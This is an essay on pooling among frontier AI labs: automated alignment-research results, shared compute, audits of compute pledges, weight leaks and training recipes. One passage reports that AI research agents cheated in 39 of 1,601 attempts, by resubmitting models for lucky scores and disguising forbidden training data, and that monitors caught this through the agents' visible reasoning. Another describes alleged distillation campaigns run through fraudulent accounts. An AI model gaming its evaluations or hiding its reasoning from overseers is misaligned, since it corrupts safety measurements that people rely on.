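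According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions, so the safety gains did not come simply from making the models less capable. They did not check whether any fix made a model more capable in a commercially useful way.

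The agents also outperformed people, though the comparison was not an equal one. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

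Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and humans closing 20%, the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also says the best agent method beat the best human one by only 20%, which would put the best human method at around 65% to 70%.

Chen and colleagues estimate that each agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips that train the models, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than a human researcher's eight-hour day.

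The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final scores, which makes the result less impressive, and the result covers only ten known failures. The title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is bolder than the paper's.

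Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score and otherwise by disguising forbidden training data. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Claude still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. If future models reason less openly, the labs may lose their best check on automated safety research.

Cheap automated research makes some kinds of pooling less valuable. The research agents mostly chose methods that were already dominant in published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. Giving the agents ideas from human experts made no measurable difference. Two labs whose agents have read the same papers will probably find similar fixes, so neither has much reason to spend months negotiating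 for the other's.

Using AI agents for safety research also makes sharing easier. Researchers often don't publish because they lack time, and these agents write up every method before they test it, which reduces the work of sharing it. Anthropic has released its research software, so other labs can run the same process. They could also replace the safety tests with tests of coding skill and use the software to look for capability gains, though a frontier lab probably has similar software already.

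Pooled results still seem to help the agents themselves. In a trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the forum where the five agents read one another's findings. Removing the survey of published research reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could partly be chance, but they suggest that labs would weaken their own automated researchers if they all stopped publishing.

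Tests are likely to become the scarcest thing labs can contribute. Methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, and the agents can't fix a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Labs would therefore gain most by pooling newly discovered failures and varied ways to test for them. Each lab could also keep some tests private and run them on fixes that other labs submit.

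Even safety results can reveal a little about a lab's recipe. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5's solution, with just over 2,000 examples, was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that ratio refers to the number of examples, a competitor can multiply the two figures and infer that the production procedure uses about 30 million.

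## Computing power

Labs that pool computing power have to decide who gets how much and who waits, because a chip that spends an hour on one lab's job can't spend the same hour on another's. By contrast, when Anthropic publishes a fix for a model that lies, every lab can use it at the same time.

Under the contribution rule, a lab that gives away an hour on its chips loses the work it would have done in that hour, whereas a lab that shares a finding still has it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic also said that its customers wanted more compute than it had, so at that average rate, each $1 million of compute it gave to a pool could cost it about $2 million in sales.

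Labs could share compute by renting it from one another, buying or building it together, reserving some for safety research, or using publicly funded machines.

### Renting from a competitor

Frontier labs already train and run models on hardware that competitors sell them. Most of the known figures come from the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 for its planned share sale.

| Lab | Supplier | Size | Term |
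|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX, which owns xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, with 90 days' notice possible from early 2027 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| OpenAI | Google | Not disclosed | Renting since 2025; purchase reportedly planned |

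Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million more of them during 2026, equivalent to over a gigawatt of capacity, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" more, starting in 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* puts the figure at about 3.5 gigawatts, citing a filing by Broadcom, which develops the chips with Google. Anthropic also leases TPU equipment from Broadcom for about $161 billion over five years.

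OpenAI's dealings with Google are less clear. OpenAI began renting Google's chips in 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). In October 2026, unnamed sources said it planned to buy some. The final terms were not yet known, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026), and both companies declined to comment. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would sell its best models through Google's cloud service.

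Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the most surprising, given how openly Elon Musk competes with Anthropic. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while selling Anthropic capacity across Colossus and Colossus II. The agreements of May 2026 were worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Later agreements raised the monthly sum to about $3.1 billion at full delivery.

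Competing labs can evidently use the same supplier's machines without trusting each other much. Each lab has its own accounts, storage and network, and a contract sets what it pays. This is closer to buying computing power than pooling it, since no lab contributes to a shared supply, but it shows that the technical problems of sharing machines are largely solved.

The hosts also have good reasons to rent to competitors. Google earns money on its chips whether customers prefer Gemini or Claude. Xataka's *DeepMind ya no es un laboratorio frontera* reports an estimate by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that over 20% of all TPUs made until the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, so they recover part of what they lose by strengthening it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI.

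### What a host can learn

According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, which "could inform their competitive strategies". What a host can learn depends on the extent of isolation, meaning the barriers around each tenant.

| What the host might learn | How | Does isolation prevent it? |
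|---|---|---|
| Scale | It counts and bills for the chips | No |
| Timing | It sees large jobs start and stop | No |
| Type of work | Training usually draws steady power, while serving customers rises and falls with their day | Mostly not |
| Structure of the model | Detailed patterns of memory use and traffic between chips | Partly |
| Weights, data and code | Reading the machines' memory or storage | Yes for other tenants and ordinary staff, but not reliably for the host itself |

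Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers can tell what type of job a customer is running, and how much compute it has used, largely from non-confidential information they already hold. Suppose a host sees 50,000 chips run at full power for 60 days, and each does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is

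50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 5.2 million ≈ 10^26 operations

California and New York count a model as a frontier model at that threshold. When the load drops on day 60, the host can guess, without reading any of the tenant's code, that a new model is ready and that a release may follow within months. Competition law discourages rivals from exchanging information such as release dates.

Isolation keeps one cloud tenant from reaching another's files, and a tenant can encrypt its stored weights with keys that only it holds. But the host owns the building, the servers and often the software that starts them, so a determined host, or an intruder with the host's access, might read the weights while the chips are using them. Confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted during use, could narrow this gap. For now, a lab relies partly on the host's concern for its reputation, because a cloud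 company caught spying on one customer would probably lose the others.

At a company such as Google, the cloud division that sees customers' usage is separate from the division that builds Gemini. A customer such as Anthropic can ask Google to promise that the two divisions won't share this information, but it can't easily check whether Google keeps that promise.

Anthropic's other defence is to divide its work across several clouds, using software it spent years building to send jobs to whichever chips suit them. No single host sees everything, although each of the largest still sees a great deal. Anthropic also plans to lease more data centres directly, with outside partners managing the sites, which would reduce its dependence on rival clouds but not end it. In June, 董 wrote in *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦* that Anthropic was negotiating for Google to guarantee its lease payments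 and planned to fill the sites with Google's chips.

### Who goes first in a shortage

Price and quantity are fairly easy to write into a contract, but priority is harder because it matters only when capacity is short, which is when the host most wants the chips for itself.

Compute was scarce throughout 2026. The yearly rental price of Nvidia's H100 chips rose 60% in twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that in June Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded its capacity, and that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens.

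In October Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that Google DeepMind's frontier research had priority for computing capacity, which can hold back cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Yet TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI wants to buy AI chips from Google* says outside demand had delayed Google's own research teams' access to TPUs. Both accounts can be true, because long contracts commit chips to customers years ahead and the priority may cover only the most important research.

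Suppose a host has 100,000 chips, rents 60,000 to a rival and uses 40,000 itself. A power fault shuts down 20,000.

- If both share the loss in proportion, the tenant keeps 48,000 chips and the host keeps 32,000.
- If the host goes first, the tenant keeps 40,000 and the host loses none. The tenant has lost a third of its capacity.

If a fault reduced computing capacity, the contract could require the host and tenant to cut their use proportionally, but the tenant couldn't see whether the fault was real or the host had chosen that week for repairs. A court might later award damages, but that would not make up for three months lost in a race to release a model.

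Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums "regardless of actual usage", according to coverage quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It can leave a contract only if the supplier fails to deliver or to fix a serious breach. Anthropic still warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", which suggests that the contracts do not remove that risk.

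The SpaceX deal is looser, since either side can end it on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so if SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic could have to fill a gap of 9 to 15 months, mostly with more expensive short-term compute. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that the SpaceX agreements could end before the replacement capacity arrives.

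Deciding whose work runs first would be even harder if labs pooled their chips as equals, because no price would settle it. Two labs might both need 20,000 chips in the same week to check whether a new model is dangerous, and the one that waited would release its model later. The pool could guarantee each lab as much computing power as it contributed, but then the labs would gain almost nothing by pooling.

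### Buying or building together

Governments that distrust each other have shared the cost of very expensive machines. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station, in which the United States and Russia took part, and ITER, an international project to develop fusion power. But ITER is nine years behind schedule, and private fusion firms are on course to overtake it.

Labs that shared computing power would save mainly because each lab's demand is uneven. Suppose two labs each need 1 gigawatt when training a big model and 0.6 gigawatts the rest of the time. If they build separately, they need 2 gigawatts in total. If they share a site and their big runs never overlap, they need only 1.6 gigawatts, or 20% less. But rivals tend to train and release at about the same time because they are responding to each other. A schedule that kept their runs apart would also let each lab know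 when the other was training, and a court might see it as an agreement to take turns.

The labs also want different hardware. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, while OpenAI is preparing to use a chip it designed with Broadcom. No two frontier labs appear to own a data centre together. OpenAI planned a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank, neither of which is a frontier lab, but it did not go ahead in that form, according to 董, and OpenAI turned to leasing.

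Rivals do share financial risk. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet* describes an arrangement from 2026:

1. Google supplies about a gigawatt of TPUs, roughly a million chips, through Broadcom.
2. A company created for the purpose buys them for $35 billion, mostly with money from outside investors.
3. Anthropic leases the chips from that company.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers about $30 billion.

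Google has guaranteed the leases of ten data-centre projects and could owe up to $44 billion if every lease failed. Anthropic gets cheaper finance because stronger companies carry part of the risk, and Google sells more chips. Neither lab learns much about the other's models, so this may be the easiest part of the computing business for rivals to share. But if Anthropic's revenue fell sharply, its competitor Google would be among those paying.

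### What a reserve for safety would hold

A reserved pool would set aside computing power for safety research, including research by people outside the labs. If five labs each had 1 gigawatt and contributed 2% of it, the pool would have 100 megawatts. One gigawatt per lab is a modest assumption, since Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

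Judging by the deals above, the 100-megawatt reserve would run about 73,000 to 100,000 chips, depending on the type. A gigawatt of Google's hardware holds about a million TPUs, or 1 kilowatt per chip including its share of the supporting equipment, so the reserve would run about 100,000 TPUs. SpaceX's first deal with Anthropic covered more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which works out to about 73,000 chips for the reserve.

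*Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale* (Kobie, 2026) describes Anthropic's deal with the cloud company Nscale for 460 megawatts over six years, which we can use to price a year of the reserve.

$45 billion ÷ (460 megawatts × 6 years) ≈ $16.3 million per megawatt per year

The reserve would then cost about $1.6 billion a year, or $326 million for each lab. SpaceX's price was higher, at $15 billion a year for at least 300 megawatts. At that rate, the reserve would cost up to $5 billion a year.

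| Comparison | Size | Against the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking | About 946 megawatts | Over nine times as large |
| Anthropic's spending on compute, at the pace of early 2026 | About $18 billion a year | Its contribution would be 1.8% of this |
| AI Safety Fund, whole pot | $12 million | Would rent the reserve for under 3 days |
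| A 2025 call for technical safety projects by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker | About $40 million | Would rent it for about 9 days |

Giving outside researchers 2% of its computing power would be a small sacrifice for a large lab, at least if it has capacity to spare, and the researchers would gain a very large amount. If customers would have bought all of that capacity, each lab could lose about $680 million a year in sales at Anthropic's average rate.

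Outsiders might struggle to use that much computing power. Chen and colleagues made 1,601 attempts at automated safety research, each taking about half an hour on one chip. Together the attempts used roughly 800 chip-hours, not counting the chips that ran the AI agents. A reserve of 100,000 chips would supply that amount in about half a minute.

Other work needs far more computing power, such as building interpretability tools for large models or training deliberately flawed ones at realistic size. But researchers outside the labs usually can't study the best models, however many chips they have. A sensible reserve would therefore start well below 100 megawatts and grow with demand. The labs would also have to host their own models on part of it, so that outsiders could run experiments without receiving the weights.

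### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's pledge of compute for safety research shows how such a pledge can fail. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike's public complaint fits the sources' account.

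The promise to the team covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if capacity later grew tenfold, the promised share would be only 2% of the new total. Outsiders could not tell how many chips the original total included, when the team should receive its share, or what counted as the team's work, so OpenAI could fall far short without breaking any term they could measure.

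### How to check a pledge

Labs still publish too little for anyone to check such a promise. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how the company divides it. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The amount spent on safety research is not public.

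A checkable pledge would need several parts.

1. The lab promises a share of all its chip-hours in each quarter, including hours on rented machines, so that the pledge grows with the lab.
2. It publishes a definition of safety work, with examples of borderline projects.
3. Its scheduling software, which already has to assign each job to particular chips, labels every job and records its length.
4. An outside auditor compares the total with cloud bills and electricity use, then inspects a random sample of the jobs labelled as safety.
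5. The lab reports how long safety teams waited for chips, because a promise of spare hours at three in the morning is worth less than it looks.

Suppose a lab has a million chips, which provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, and pledges 2% of that time, or about 175 million chip-hours. The auditor samples 400 of the jobs labelled as pledged work, giving longer jobs a proportionally higher chance of selection, and finds that 60 were product work. That is 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The verified figure is roughly 149 million chip-hours, or 1.7% of the total, so the lab has missed its target. The auditor needs to read the project descriptions but does not need access to the model weights.

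### Keeping the reserve for safety

The main objection to a reserve is that its chips could just as easily be used for capability work. This is one reason Bucknall and colleagues rated shared infrastructure worse than protocols. Researchers could misdescribe their work, or do honest safety work that turns out to improve models' general ability, as happened with RLHF.

Some safeguards would help.

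- Outside specialists could review each proposal before it gets time, much as astronomers compete for hours on a telescope. This works for planned projects but is slow for urgent ones.
- The operator could limit the size of any one job. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 2,000 chips running for 30 days do about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the 10^26 threshold. The limit would prevent anyone from training a frontier model from scratch, but smaller runs could still improve an existing one.
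- An independent operator could keep records of every job. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training, so that an inspector can later check what a developer did. A reserve could require this as a condition of use.
- Users could have to publish their results, with a delay for dangerous ones. A lab that wanted to use the reserve for private product work would then have less to gain.

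None of these safeguards stops a lab from cutting its own safety research to supply the reserve. Suppose a lab that uses 30 megawatts for safety research gives 20 to the reserve and keeps 10 for its own work. Even if every job in the reserve were genuine, the lab would have added no safety compute, only made some of it more visible. Auditors should therefore measure the lab's total safety compute, inside and outside the reserve, and compare it with the previous year's.

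### Public research computing

The United States already has a small pool to which rival labs contribute. The National AI Research Resource began as a two-year pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research. It gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed up as partners, along with chip makers. Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits.

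Companies donate to the NSF, a government agency that acts as a neutral third party. Researchers apply to the NSF for computing time, and no lab sees a competitor's systems. Free riding also matters less, since a firm that gives nothing doesn't take chips away from one that does. The labs mostly donate credits for their own services, which cost them little and introduce future customers to their products.

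The programme is far smaller than its designers wanted. In January 2023 a government task force recommended that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. At the Nscale price, the whole sum would rent only about 27 megawatts of compute over those six years. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported a "lean and sustainable" version. The NSF then invited bids to run an operations centre that would take the programme beyond its pilot, and offered up to $35 million. That would pay for about eight days' rent on the 100-megawatt reserve. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 and again in 2025 to give the programme a permanent legal basis.

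The programme serves every field that uses AI, from medicine to climate science, so safety researchers compete with many others for a small supply of computing time. The labs could add to this supply more easily than they could build their own reserve, because the programme already has an operator, an application process and a government sponsor. They could pay for a separate safety allocation, which the NSF's reviewers would award. This would also carry less antitrust risk than a pool that the labs ran themselves, because no group of competitors would decide how much each firm contributed or who received the time.

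## Model weights and training recipes

A chip can do only one lab's work at a time, which limits how far labs can pool computing power. But any number of firms could use the same weights or training recipe at once, and copying either costs almost nothing. That is also why labs guard them closely, since a lab can't take back a copy it has handed over.

### What a copy gives away

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, calls models the "crown jewels" of frontier AI companies. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. Anyone with the weights gets the model's abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions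 of dollars that went into training it.

A rival with the weights could run the model, study its structure, train it further on the rival's own data, remove its safeguards and use it to train other models without paying for queries. In the contribution rule, d, the competitive loss, is therefore close to the model's whole commercial value.

Model weights shared with a limited group have leaked before, and the developers could do little about it afterward. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

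Recipes are even easier to steal. According to Toner, private knowledge about designing and training models is often just a few sentences, perhaps only one, which a thief could find in an internal document or chat. In 2023 an attacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how the company develops its technology. Suppliers also hold parts of the recipe. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American labs.

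A training recipe includes knowledge of what doesn't work. If a lab learns that a promising method fails on very large models, sharing that in one sentence could save a competitor a training run costing millions of dollars.

### What one efficiency gain is worth

Anthropic's compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. By the Tom's Hardware estimate given earlier, at least $5.9 billion of the 2026 bill went to training, research and internal use, or about $11.8 billion a year at that pace.

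Suppose an Anthropic researcher finds a way to train a model to the same standard with 20% less compute, and the method applies to half of this spending.

$11.8 billion × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ $1.2 billion a year

The lab could also keep its spending the same and get 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much useful training. Anthropic's compute bill grew about 3.8-fold in a year. At that rate, getting the same improvement through spending alone would take about two months, so the trick gives the lab a lead of roughly that length. The researcher could explain it to a friend at another lab in one conversation.

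If Anthropic told a rival, it would still save its $1.2 billion, but it would lose the lead. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is $5.6 billion a month, so if losing the lead moved 5% of its sales to the rival for two months, it would lose $560 million in sales. The 20% and 5% are invented, and the 5% is very hard to estimate.

On these numbers, swapping for an equally good trick would save Anthropic another $1.2 billion, though competition would probably pass most of the benefit to customers. Each lab would also have to trust that the rival is sending its best trick, because it has no way to check.

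### How long a secret lasts

Labs would lose less by sharing recipes if the secrets in them soon became common knowledge anyway. Several kinds of evidence suggest that many of these secrets do, though each measures something slightly different.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, the 20% saving above equals about two and a half months of the field's normal progress. The estimate covers how fast methods improve but not how fast one lab's private methods reach another.

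OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the training method and the full chain of thought private. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, a little over four months later, along with its weights and a paper on its training. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that open-weight models such as R1 trailed the best models by about three months on average.

That figure probably understates how long the leading labs' secrets last.

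- It counts from a model's public release, and a lab may have used the model or its methods internally for months by then.
- It relies on benchmarks, which followers can train towards. A model that matches a rival's scores may still be worse at long or unusual tasks.
- Followers can learn from a released model by questioning it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and a model that few people can query is harder to imitate.

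Staff also take secrets with them when they change jobs. California, where several of the main American labs are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave may not take files, but they remember which experiments worked. Toner notes that researchers frequently transfer this kind of knowledge between companies and between countries.

Labs do sue over trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain them, which OpenAI denied. Legal action may deter people from copying files, but it is too slow to protect a lead. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took large volumes of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. On Epoch's estimate, the compute needed for a given result falls to an eighth in two years, so a training secret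 as old as the material Ding took would have lost most of its value before the verdict.

### Whether decay makes secrets worth sharing

One could argue that secrecy is mostly wasted effort because rivals rediscover the important ideas within months, hire the people who had them, or infer them from the finished product. Spies may already have some of these ideas too, since Toner points out that commercially sensitive information held inside the companies is exposed to espionage. On this view, labs duplicate much of each other's research and keep their publications closed to protect an advantage that will soon vanish.

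The labs can reply that customers pay them for being a few months ahead. Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. When sales more than double in three months, the lab with the best model can win customers worth billions of dollars a year, some of whom will stay after rivals catch up. Labs also expect their models to help build the next ones. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing for its share sale to mean that using its models to build better ones is the core of its business plan, and that it would lose to rivals otherwise. If that is right, a three-month lead could grow before rivals catch up.

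I find the labs' reply stronger for new secrets and the other argument stronger for old ones. That doesn't mean labs should swap recipes after a delay, because delay reduces what each lab receives as well as what it gives up. In the earlier invented example, the lab lost 20 by sharing its own recipe and had an even chance of receiving the rival's, which was worth 10. Suppose both values halve every six months. After 14 months they have fallen to about 4 and 2, and the lab's expected gain is (0.5 × 2) − 4 − 1 = −4. A longer delay would shrink this loss but never turn it into a gain.

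Labs therefore publish old methods mainly for other reasons, such as attracting researchers or winning developers' goodwill. A delay still helps when someone other than a rival wants the information. For example, an auditor investigating why a model misbehaved could learn a lot from an 18-month-old recipe, and the lab would lose little by sharing it.

### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

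Rivals can obtain part of a model's value without its weights or recipe by distilling it. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

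| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Share of the total | What the lab mainly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

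DeepSeek's accounts, for example, gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. Many thousands of such requests produce training examples from which another model can learn to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against a rubric, which let Claude serve as the reward model in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Metadata from some of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that the newest capabilities are valuable to a lab trying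 to catch up.

Other American labs made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. Google also reported distillation attempts. The companies chose what evidence to release, and Anthropic has long supported the limits on chip exports to China that it said the campaigns undermined. Still, similar reports from three companies are better evidence than a report from one.

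It is far less certain how much the campaigns helped. Anthropic says the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Toner told the Senate that public information does not show how significant distillation is, and that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers can follow so closely. She said their own researchers have made real innovations, and that American secrets can also reach them through cyber intrusions and insiders. Distillation can replace some of the work of making training data, but it can't reproduce a whole model.

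The number of exchanges does not settle the matter. If each of the 16 million replies ran to 2,000 tokens, the labs collected 32 billion tokens, or about 24 billion words. That would be around 1% or less of the text used to train a frontier model, which runs to trillions of words. But a small amount of well-chosen material at the end of training can change a model a great deal. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the whole collection would cost only about $800,000.

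What counts as wrongdoing is also disputed, and Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside the question of how it differs from standard industry practice. Labs distil their own models all the time, and academics distil other people's with little complaint. The American companies object that the Chinese labs broke the terms of service to build competing products, which is mainly a breach of contract. It is unsettled whether recreating a competitor's training data this way also counts as taking its trade secrets. Toner warns that a crackdown could catch legitimate customers and draw staff away from more serious threats.

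### Open-weight releases

Labs sometimes share their model weights, most simply through an open-weight release. Meta did this for years with its Llama models, Google does it with Gemma, and DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have done it with their leading models.

- The lab has something better. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, two days before it launched the much stronger GPT‑5, so the competitive loss was small.
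- The lab earns its money elsewhere. Meta sells advertising, so it could give models away and still benefit if developers everywhere built on them.
- The lab is behind. DeepSeek had fewer customers to lose than OpenAI did, and R1 brought it worldwide attention.

Open releases also usually leave out much of the training recipe. OpenAI published the architecture of gpt-oss but not its training data. DeepSeek explained the method behind R1 in unusual detail but did not release all of its training data.

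A lab can't recall weights once it has published them, so it has to consider safety before release. OpenAI had its researchers train gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, on the assumption that somebody else would try. They judged that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Given what Mythos Preview could do, a lab could hardly expect the same test of its best model to be as reassuring.

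An open release differs from pooling in that recipients don't have to give anything back. Labs tend to openly release models they no longer depend on.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI is the best example of a company getting a frontier lab's current technology. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, when it had no frontier model of its own to protect, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By late 2025 it had invested about $13.8 billion, and its roughly 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

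The two companies rewrote their deal in October 2025 and again on 27 April 2026.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026, still current in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until 2030, or sooner if a panel of experts verified AGI | OpenAI is ending transfers beyond what Microsoft needs to sell products |
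| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, with no cap | 20% of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from selling OpenAI's technology | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Its developer service only on Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud, though products come to Microsoft's first |

The current licence and payment terms come from Microsoft (2026). HotHardware puts the cap at $38 billion. The passage on research transfers relies on OpenAI's statement to the Financial Times that it had set up a "wind-down process", as reported in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The revised deal also scrapped the AGI condition.

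The 2025 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI treated finished models separately from the knowledge of how to make them. Windows Report's *Microsoft’s IP Rights No Longer Covers OpenAI’s Consumer Hardware* reproduces the companies' definition of research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. OpenAI stated that this did not include model architecture, weights or the code for running and adjusting models, and that Microsoft kept its rights to all of those. Microsoft's licence to the weights, which security experts worry about most, therefore lasted longer than its licence to the research methods.

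This makes sense commercially. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's model for a customer, both companies can count the use and divide the money. Nobody can count how often an engineer uses an idea, so if Microsoft learns a better training method from OpenAI, it can keep applying the method to its own models and OpenAI will never bill it for that use.

In 2026 Microsoft announced seven such models, led by a reasoning model called MAI-Thinking-1, which it said it had trained from scratch on licensed data without distilling OpenAI's models. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's private methods went into the new models, so HotHardware's conclusion that OpenAI in effect helped to train its biggest rival may be too strong. Still, OpenAI would have an understandable reason to stop sending research to a company that had started to compete with it.

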